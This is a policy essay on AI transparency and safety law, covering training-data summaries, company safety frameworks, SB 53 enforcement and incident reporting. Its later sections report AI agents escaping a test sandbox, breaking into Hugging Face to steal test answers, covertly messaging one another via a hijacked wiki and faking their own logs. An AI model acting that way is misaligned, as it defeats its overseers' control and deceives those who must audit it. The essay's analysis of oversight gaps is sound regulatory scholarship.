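| Most relevant domains crawled (EU) | Anthropic listed kinds of site and mentioned domains such as ".com, .org, and .net" | We crawled 2 million domains. The attached file lists the largest 200,000 and the share of our text that came from each. |
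| Personal information (AB 2013) | OpenAI: "some of our data may include personal information" | Dataset 7 holds 40 million posts from a named health forum, with usernames. Our filter for email addresses missed 3% of them in a test on 10,000 posts. |
| Purpose of the datasets (AB 2013) | Inflection AI: its "public benefit mission" | We used Dataset 7 in the last stage of training, to improve answers to medical questions. |

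The first specific answer is close to what the EU already asks for. Under the EU's July 2025 template, large providers were to list the top 10% of the domains they had crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra also describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, without naming any.

When a company gives specific answers in a data summary or privacy notice, other people can contradict them. The forum's owner could object that it never gave permission, and a former employee could report that the filter missed far more than 3%. Nobody can contradict OpenAI's sentence, because "may include" is true whether the data describe one person or a billion.

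Shen and colleagues mention a similar effect in food labelling. After the US began requiring sesame labels, more products listed sesame as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer can likewise reduce its risk of a penalty by disclosing in general terms that it uses every kind of data.

Even vague documents can contradict each other. OpenAI wrote in its California summary that it started collecting data in about 2018, but in its summary for GPT-6 Astra it gave the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist until 2015, so the 2013 date may cover pages that other organisations collected, but a reader cannot tell. A regulator could spot the discrepancy within minutes and ask OpenAI about it, much as the EPA could have compared the percentages that factories reported for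 the same sewage plant.

### Why honest answers might not be enough

One of the three gaps Shen and colleagues describe in training-data laws is the specification gap, between what a law aims to do and what it requires developers to disclose. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would ease worries about copyright. But an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on her drawing needs a way to submit it and get a yes or no, which no current law requires developers to offer. According to Popular AI, a summary can give her at most a source and a collection period to investigate.

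Lobbying explains part of this gap. An early version of AB 2013 required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

Companies must disclose information, but the means of making them do it accurately are weak. Even for food labels, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading claims between 1998 and 2008. Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for weak enforcement of AB 2013. Under California's unfair competition law, an artist would have to show that she lost money because a developer failed to disclose something. Even then she could win only a court order or her money back, so suing for copyright infringement would make far more sense.

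The impact gap is the gap between disclosing information and changing behaviour. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's hygiene grade can eat elsewhere, but AI developers have mostly trained on as much of the internet as they could get, so a customer who objects to that has few alternatives. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profit groups, who can explain them to everyone else. AB 2013 had only just taken effect when they wrote, so they base their case for this gap on older mandates, not on AI.

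### Checking a claim against the finished model

A developer's claim that it trained on a particular dataset is much easier to test than a claim that it trained on nothing else. Models usually predict their training text better than similar text, so a tester can compare how well the model predicts passages from the dataset with how well it predicts similar passages it has never seen. To test the second claim, the tester would have to guess what data the developer didn't disclose.

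Some facts leave no trace in a model. Questioning a chatbot won't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it.

Access to the data would help, but an inspector would still have to decide what to look for. Searching for exact phrases from a novel would miss a paraphrase or a translation. One promising method is for a publisher to plant a unique string of text, called a canary, in its pages. If a later model recognises the string, the publisher has strong evidence that the developer used those pages. Canaries only help publishers who planted them in advance, and a developer could try to filter them out. Shen and colleagues also suggest that developers could commit to a dataset cryptographically before training and later prove that they used nothing else, but existing methods are slow at the scale of large models.

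For now, the people best placed to expose a false summary are probably employees, data suppliers and lawyers who obtain internal records in a lawsuit.

### Scoring the cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test scores, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. A fixed template, like the one for the EU's training-data summary, would solve the naming problem.

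Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models. A program searched the web for evidence on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Leading developers scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Documentation was weakest on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points.

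A vote among three models corrects an error made by one of them, but not one they all make. A document the search missed would count as absent. The scores measure whether the developer covered a topic, so a detailed false statement would score higher than a single honest sentence. At this price, a regulator could use such a tool to decide which documents its staff should read first, but I would not base a fine on it.

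*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering training data, computing power, safety tests and how customers use the models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Scores fell partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, that scored badly. Six companies, including Mistral, which lost 37 points, also did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. The new criteria alone could explain why Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, but Meta's loss of 29 and OpenAI's loss of 14 are harder to explain that way. AI21 Labs clearly became less transparent, since it disclosed its training compute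 and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

xAI scored about 80% in the study by Mamirov and colleagues but 14 out of 100 in the index. Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety topics, which xAI's documents focus on, while the index also covers training data, energy use and customers. A transparency score therefore depends mostly on what its designers chose to count.

The mandates cover only a small part of the index. A company could comply fully with SB 53, AB 2013 and the EU rules and still score poorly, because much of what it must document in Europe goes only to regulators.

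### The case for short disclosures

Developers have serious reasons to keep these documents short. xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is a strong argument for keeping the proportions, filters and order of training secret, but a weaker one for withholding the names of websites, whose owners can often see a company's crawler in their server logs.

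Legal exposure probably matters more. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. That is 600,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of AB 2013. As Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), OpenAI's copyright counsel urged California legislators in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, which is the disclosure the illustrator would need.

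Full disclosure also carries security risks. A complete list of crawled sites would help an attacker decide where to plant text meant to corrupt the next model, and detailed accounts of dangerous-capability tests could help people misuse the current one. SB 53 handles this problem fairly well. Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, which they cannot do with the general descriptions published under AB 2013.

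System cards suggest that companies can be specific when they want to be. For GPT-5, OpenAI published extensive safety test results, including tests by several outside organisations. Good test results can win customers, but a precise list of data sources mostly helps competitors and plaintiffs.

xAI's lawsuit has not stopped the law so far. The company argues that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. xAI has meanwhile posted a summary of its own, which also describes its sources in broad groups.

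California's lawyers argue that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. That argument makes the law easier to defend, but it may also make it awkward for the state to punish a company later for publishing a description that is too general.

Legislators are considering much stricter rules. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. In the United States, the proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to publish one record of their training data and another of the data their models use in operation, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. An itemised list would be much easier to prove wrong, because authors could check whether their books were missing.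 An honest list would also be far more expensive for developers, since every entry could lead to a lawsuit. In the three-choice model, this higher a requires a higher q, so developers would have more reason to leave works out unless regulators checked the lists.

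## Do published safety frameworks bind the companies that write them?

A training-data summary describes what a developer has already done, while a safety framework also describes what the developer will do about severe risks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company can break the law through its conduct as well as its paperwork, although it writes the commitments itself.

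### The duties under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million (McGuireWoods, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to, among other things, deciding whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, responding to those that are, protecting its models from theft and using outside assessors. The law is about catastrophic risks, roughly incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

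SB 53 sets no danger threshold of its own and prescribes no safeguard. Its other demands are mostly about keeping the document current and honest. A large developer must:

- review its framework at least once a year
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, in the transparency report for each new model
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework

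A company may redact its framework on the same conditions as a transparency report. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators cut this maximum from $10 million. They also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and kept risk assessments of models in internal use out of public view. Developers send summaries of these assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

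Because the developer writes its own rules, the size of its legal risk depends on how much it promises. Suppose a framework contains n commitments that an outsider could test, the company breaks each one with probability f in a given year, and the state proves a breach with probability q. Then

expected penalty = n × f × q × $1,000,000

If f is 5% and q is 20%, a framework with 20 testable commitments costs the company an average of $200,000 a year in penalties. One with two such commitments costs $20,000, and one with none costs nothing.

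These sums are tiny for the companies involved. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so a $1 million fine would be like fining a household worth $500,000 about 70 cents. But a proven breach would also help people suing the company and embarrass it in front of customers, and a company that makes more testable promises can be caught breaking more of them.

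There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence when nobody knows enough to write good rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and the state checks their claims. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. More than a year after the law passed, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be, according to the Carnegie report.

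### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have copied the basic idea, with different arrangements for checking.

| Rule | What the largest developers owe | Who checks that they keep their word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, which they must follow | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator; penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
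| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | An independent auditor, hired by the developer, reviews whether it complies with its own policies |
| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a report on each model, for companies that sign the code | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

The audit in the Illinois bill is the biggest departure, but the bill was still waiting for the governor's signature when Fortune (2026) described it in June. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show compliance with the AI Act, whose penalties are far larger than any state's.

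These state laws may not last in their current form. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, two members of Congress circulated a draft in June 2026 that would make the three-state model federal law. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November.

### What the frameworks contained

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. The median score on each of these four dimensions was between 16% and 21%, and no company scored above 35% overall.

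The criteria were demanding. Few companies, for example, had set a numerical limit on how much risk they would accept. Nuclear engineers have decades of failure data to work with and AI developers don't, so some low scores are understandable. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company combining the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 52%. A typical company could have more than doubled its score by copying its rivals, so difficulty alone cannot explain the low scores.

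A company could earn a high score and then ignore its framework, because the scores are based on the text. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions, which a score for a single version would not show.

### Breaking a rule and rewriting it

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that publishes Gallagher's newsletter, tracks these changes and looks for breaches. It exists to criticise AI companies, so its reading of ambiguous wording calls for some caution, but many of the underlying facts are public.

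The easiest breach to see was of a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. It is hard to know whether xAI made that model more honest in general or just got its score under the limit. The promises Gallagher describes from other companies were harder to test.

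Google's framework has a vaguer trigger, calling for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, and the score on a difficult reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That seems to be a material increase. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones confirming the update was safe to launch. If so, it may have followed the framework, but users could not have known that at the time.

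OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their own safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a model, but it dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

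Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He wrote that the old rules created enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls because of it. A stricter promise can therefore produce less reliable evidence. If an honest test result would force a pause costing $1 billion, a $1 million penalty could not make honesty worthwhile, even if the state caught every false result.

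Without a promise to withhold dangerous models, companies have less reason to understate risks, and their assessments may become more candid. But less depends on those assessments, and a company could report in detail that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. Whether this is worse than a promise that discourages candor depends on whether anyone outside the company can act on a candid report, and so far governments have had little power to do so.

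SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. As worded, the rule would apparently let a developer adopt weaker rules, release a model under them the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, the release would look to readers like a breach of the published framework, though it would be legal. Requiring companies to publish material changes before relying on them would fix this, but it would slow a company that needed to tighten its rules urgently.

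### The February allegation

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its users, hides its abilities or sabotages safety work. It alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated SB 53.

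Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, it had concluded that the model did not have that ability.

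OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, thought the original wording was unambiguous.

The dispute points to a problem with the law even if OpenAI was right. The company wrote the rule, noticed the ambiguity, chose the interpretation that required less and announced it on the day of release. In ordinary contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no obvious equivalent, and nobody outside OpenAI had a chance to settle the question before the model was released. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would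 not confirm or deny an investigation.

The same question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

### Two documents at OpenAI

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to write a separate document for the law, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If that description is fair, the law held Anthropic only to vague commitments and left its detailed ones voluntary.

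OpenAI made a similar move in May 2026 when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says the document is its framework for the purposes of SB 53 and also a public summary of a fuller framework it keeps under the EU's code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the place where it may go beyond what the law requires.

The Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Three of the four have a three-tier table. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources do, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

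In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned any of these tiers to the models it had released since May. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards rate them on the Preparedness Framework's scale and do not mention the tiers. If a court counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

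OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the Governance Framework explains how its practices line up with specific legal requirements.

Whether this was a breach depends heavily on a few words in OpenAI's Governance Framework. OpenAI commits itself to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the word "appropriate" occurs more than a dozen times in the document. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Forlini reports that each tier carries its own mitigations, but in the framework OpenAI attaches none to any tier and says only that it will choose "appropriate" measures. However, OpenAI also writes, without such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.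 SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessments and their results.

The missing label hardly matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as "Critical" on the Preparedness scale, and it rated Astra Critical, so a reader can work out Astra's tier. The gap is more serious for loss of control, which the Midas Project says is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does have a section on alignment, and its change log shows that OpenAI added to the discussion of the limits of those tests six days after release. But to assign a tier, OpenAI would have to state whether the model can reliably avoid detection, which is harder to answer publicly than how it scored on particular tests.

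A company can have good reasons to keep two documents. Laws in different places use different definitions, and a safety team needs to revise its working rules more often than lawyers want to revise a legal filing. Keeping both can also be decoupling, if the company wrote the legal document to satisfy regulators and nobody consults it when deciding whether to release a model. The system cards alone don't show which is true of OpenAI, but its internal records could.

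| Evidence | Sensible division of labour | Decoupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier assessments for the three releases | Staff wrote them before each launch, perhaps in a report for European regulators | Nobody wrote them, or staff wrote them after the September allegation |
| Link between the two rating scales | A written rule converts High and Critical into tiers | The safety team does not use the tiers |
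| Loss of control | Someone assessed it, and the people who approved the launch read the result | Nobody assessed it, because the working framework did not ask |
| A model that reaches a higher tier | OpenAI adds safeguards or delays the release | Nothing changes except the paperwork |

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Governance Framework and decides which ones are necessary. This is normal for a legal document, but it suggests that engineers are not the framework's main users. The firmest deadlines in it are for paperwork, and an auditor could easily confirm that OpenAI had met them without learning whether any model was safe. OpenAI will publish material changes within 30 days, reassess the framework every 12 months and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

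OpenAI could have answered much of the September complaint by publishing a short table that converts one scale into the other. The missing table is only weak evidence of decoupling, since a company that expects to be sued has reasons to publish as little as possible.

### Should frameworks share a template?

OpenAI's Governance Framework credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing these policies. METR has also published a template for them. A common layout would help readers, who currently have to compare a dozen documents that use different names and scales for similar risks. Even OpenAI's two documents rate the same models on different scales. Including a heading for loss of control in every framework would also make it obvious when a company had left that section empty.

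As with the Swiss privacy policies, shared wording helps most on points that should be the same for everyone. In a safety framework, those include the definition of a catastrophic risk, the date of the next review and how employees can report a concern. Companies already borrow some of this wording. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

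Capability thresholds and safeguards should differ between companies, because they depend on each company's models and how it releases them. If a template supplies ready-made sentences for these parts, companies will probably paste them in, and a dozen frameworks will contain identical promises of "appropriate" measures. A template with blanks for a test, a number and a named decision-maker is much harder to fill with boilerplate. If the template is public, readers can also remove every sentence that matches it and see what the company wrote itself.

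### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over conduct in testing, in the state's first major lawsuit against a frontier developer. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. By the end of September, Bonta had announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

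The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about how well it contained them, and failed to follow its own internal policies. These allegations are very close to what SB 53 prohibits, since the law requires developers to follow their frameworks and not to mislead people about doing so.

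However, the complaint's caption cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the introduction does not mention SB 53 either. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the caption suggests that the state is not relying mainly on SB 53's own penalties.

There are plausible reasons for that choice. Under the nuisance and unfair competition laws, a court can order OpenAI to stop the testing, which is what the state wants, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides for monetary penalties. The Governance Framework's wording would also complicate a claim based on it. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The state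 would first have to argue that OpenAI's commitments covered those models.

One sentence in the security section might have helped the state. OpenAI writes that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated environment with limited outside connections. It published this in May, about two months before agents got out of such an environment. OpenAI could answer that "restricted" and "by default" never promised a perfect barrier, and that the sentence describes protection against insiders. Even so, the sentence makes a factual claim about a system that investigators can examine, and few other sentences in the document do.

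An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Every major lab may have identified the problem, but the state's case is about how OpenAI handled it.

The investigation also shows how little the state could learn from the published documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If a court accepts that account, even an attorney general with subpoena power struggled to find out whether OpenAI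 followed its own policies. The Midas Project has only the published text, so it can compare one document with another, but it cannot sue under SB 53 when they conflict.

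## Will AI incident reports record what goes wrong?

According to its lawsuit, California had to investigate OpenAI to learn how often the company had lost control of its agents. A duty to report incidents should let governments learn of such events without an investigation. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions with such a duty for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. California joined them in January 2026.

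### What developers must report, and to whom

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days after the developer discovers it | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| SB 53, emergencies | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | January 2026 |
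| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as hiring software | 15 days for most incidents | National authorities | In practice, probably December 2027 |

The start date of the Article 73 duty is uncertain. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance, gave August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably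 have little effect before they apply. As of last summer, the Commission had not published its final guidance on the article.

The EU defines a serious incident as an event that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025). A single death qualifies, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly.

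California's threshold is much higher. According to the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
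3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the first category, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. The same gap weakens the 24-hour emergency deadline, which applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, because three of the four categories require harm to have occurred. The bill was broader until September 2025, when legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53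 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the amendments.

An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Every developer of a frontier model must file one, but the law's penalties section covers only large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

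### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability that they were taking. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

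Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories do not apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the event against the fourth category and found each part of that category uncertain.

The first part is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR's investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That report makes deception much easier to argue, but the state had given its answer before it came out.

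The second part concerns the purpose of the test. OpenAI meant the test to provoke hacking, not deception against itself, so the exception for tests probably does not apply.

The remaining requirement is that the event demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could reasonably think that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without instructions met it. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the potential damage, and that this event was a long way from mass injury. The law provides no way to settle the question. If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, most people would call that material, but nobody can estimate either number. A developer also has to decide whether the risk rose materially before it knows whether it owes a report, although the state needs the report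 to judge the risk.

There is a case for a high threshold. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But New York and Illinois use the same definition, so an event that falls outside it in California also falls outside it in those states.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said he believed the break-in would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had reason to defend his record, but the claim is plausible. SB 1047 would have counted it as an incident when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the event still had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that too. OpenAI had opposed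 SB 1047, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

### The same events in Europe

The European rules produced reports, though it is not entirely clear why. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act, and they note that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* questions whether it was reportable, because the Article 55 duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Both may be right, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. If so, a future break-in involving only unreleased models, which are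 often a company's most capable, might not be reportable.

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but will not disclose when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it arrived without undue delay. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the posts caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

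Outside researchers discovered the wiki, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. This is a problem for any rule that requires developers to report what they find, because a company that looks less carefully has less to report. Under SB 53, the 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it.

The AI Office's powers give Europe more ways to follow up than California has. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the unit that uses these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect in August, according to TNW.

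### What a count of zero would mean

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a total number of incident reports for 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page through which developers and members of the public can report to the state, gives no count. California's first official summary, due from 1 January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, and the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. The only figures for Europe come from individual filings that have become known.

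Readers will learn very little if the Californian summary shows zero incidents. Suppose there were either no critical safety incidents or ten, with equal probability. If companies report each incident with a probability of 90%, ten incidents would almost never produce zero reports, so a zero would make it almost certain that there were none. If they report each one with a probability of 5%, ten incidents would produce zero reports about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a zero would raise your confidence that there were none from 50% to only 63%.

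Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. A count of zero could also mean that a developer noticed something and decided it fell below the threshold, as the state decided about Hugging Face. This is another case of null compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

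### Estimating the missing reports from two lists

A regulator can estimate how many incidents its list is missing by comparing it with a list somebody else keeps. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of a fish population, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose the regulator's list has 40 incidents, a list kept by journalists has 30, and 10 appear on both. The regulator has caught 10 of the journalists' 30, or one third. If it catches the same share of all incidents, its 40 are a third of the total:

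total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 10 = 120

The official list is then missing 80 incidents, or two thirds of the total. The two lists together contain 60 different incidents (40 + 30 − 10), so another 60 are on neither. Because the overlap is only 10, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 70 to 160.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. This is usually false, because a spectacular incident tends to reach both. Suppose there are 20 notorious incidents, each with a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and 200 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each list would have about 38 incidents, with about 18 in common, and the formula would give a total of roughly 80 instead of 220. So when the lists tend to include the same incidents, the estimate is too low, and the official record is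 even less complete than the estimate suggests.

The estimate could also be too high, if reporting quietly to the state lets companies keep stories out of the news and so makes the overlap too small. For AI incidents, an estimate that is too low is probably more likely, since journalists and regulators both heard about the Hugging Face incident but don't hear about an escape that a company fixes in an afternoon.

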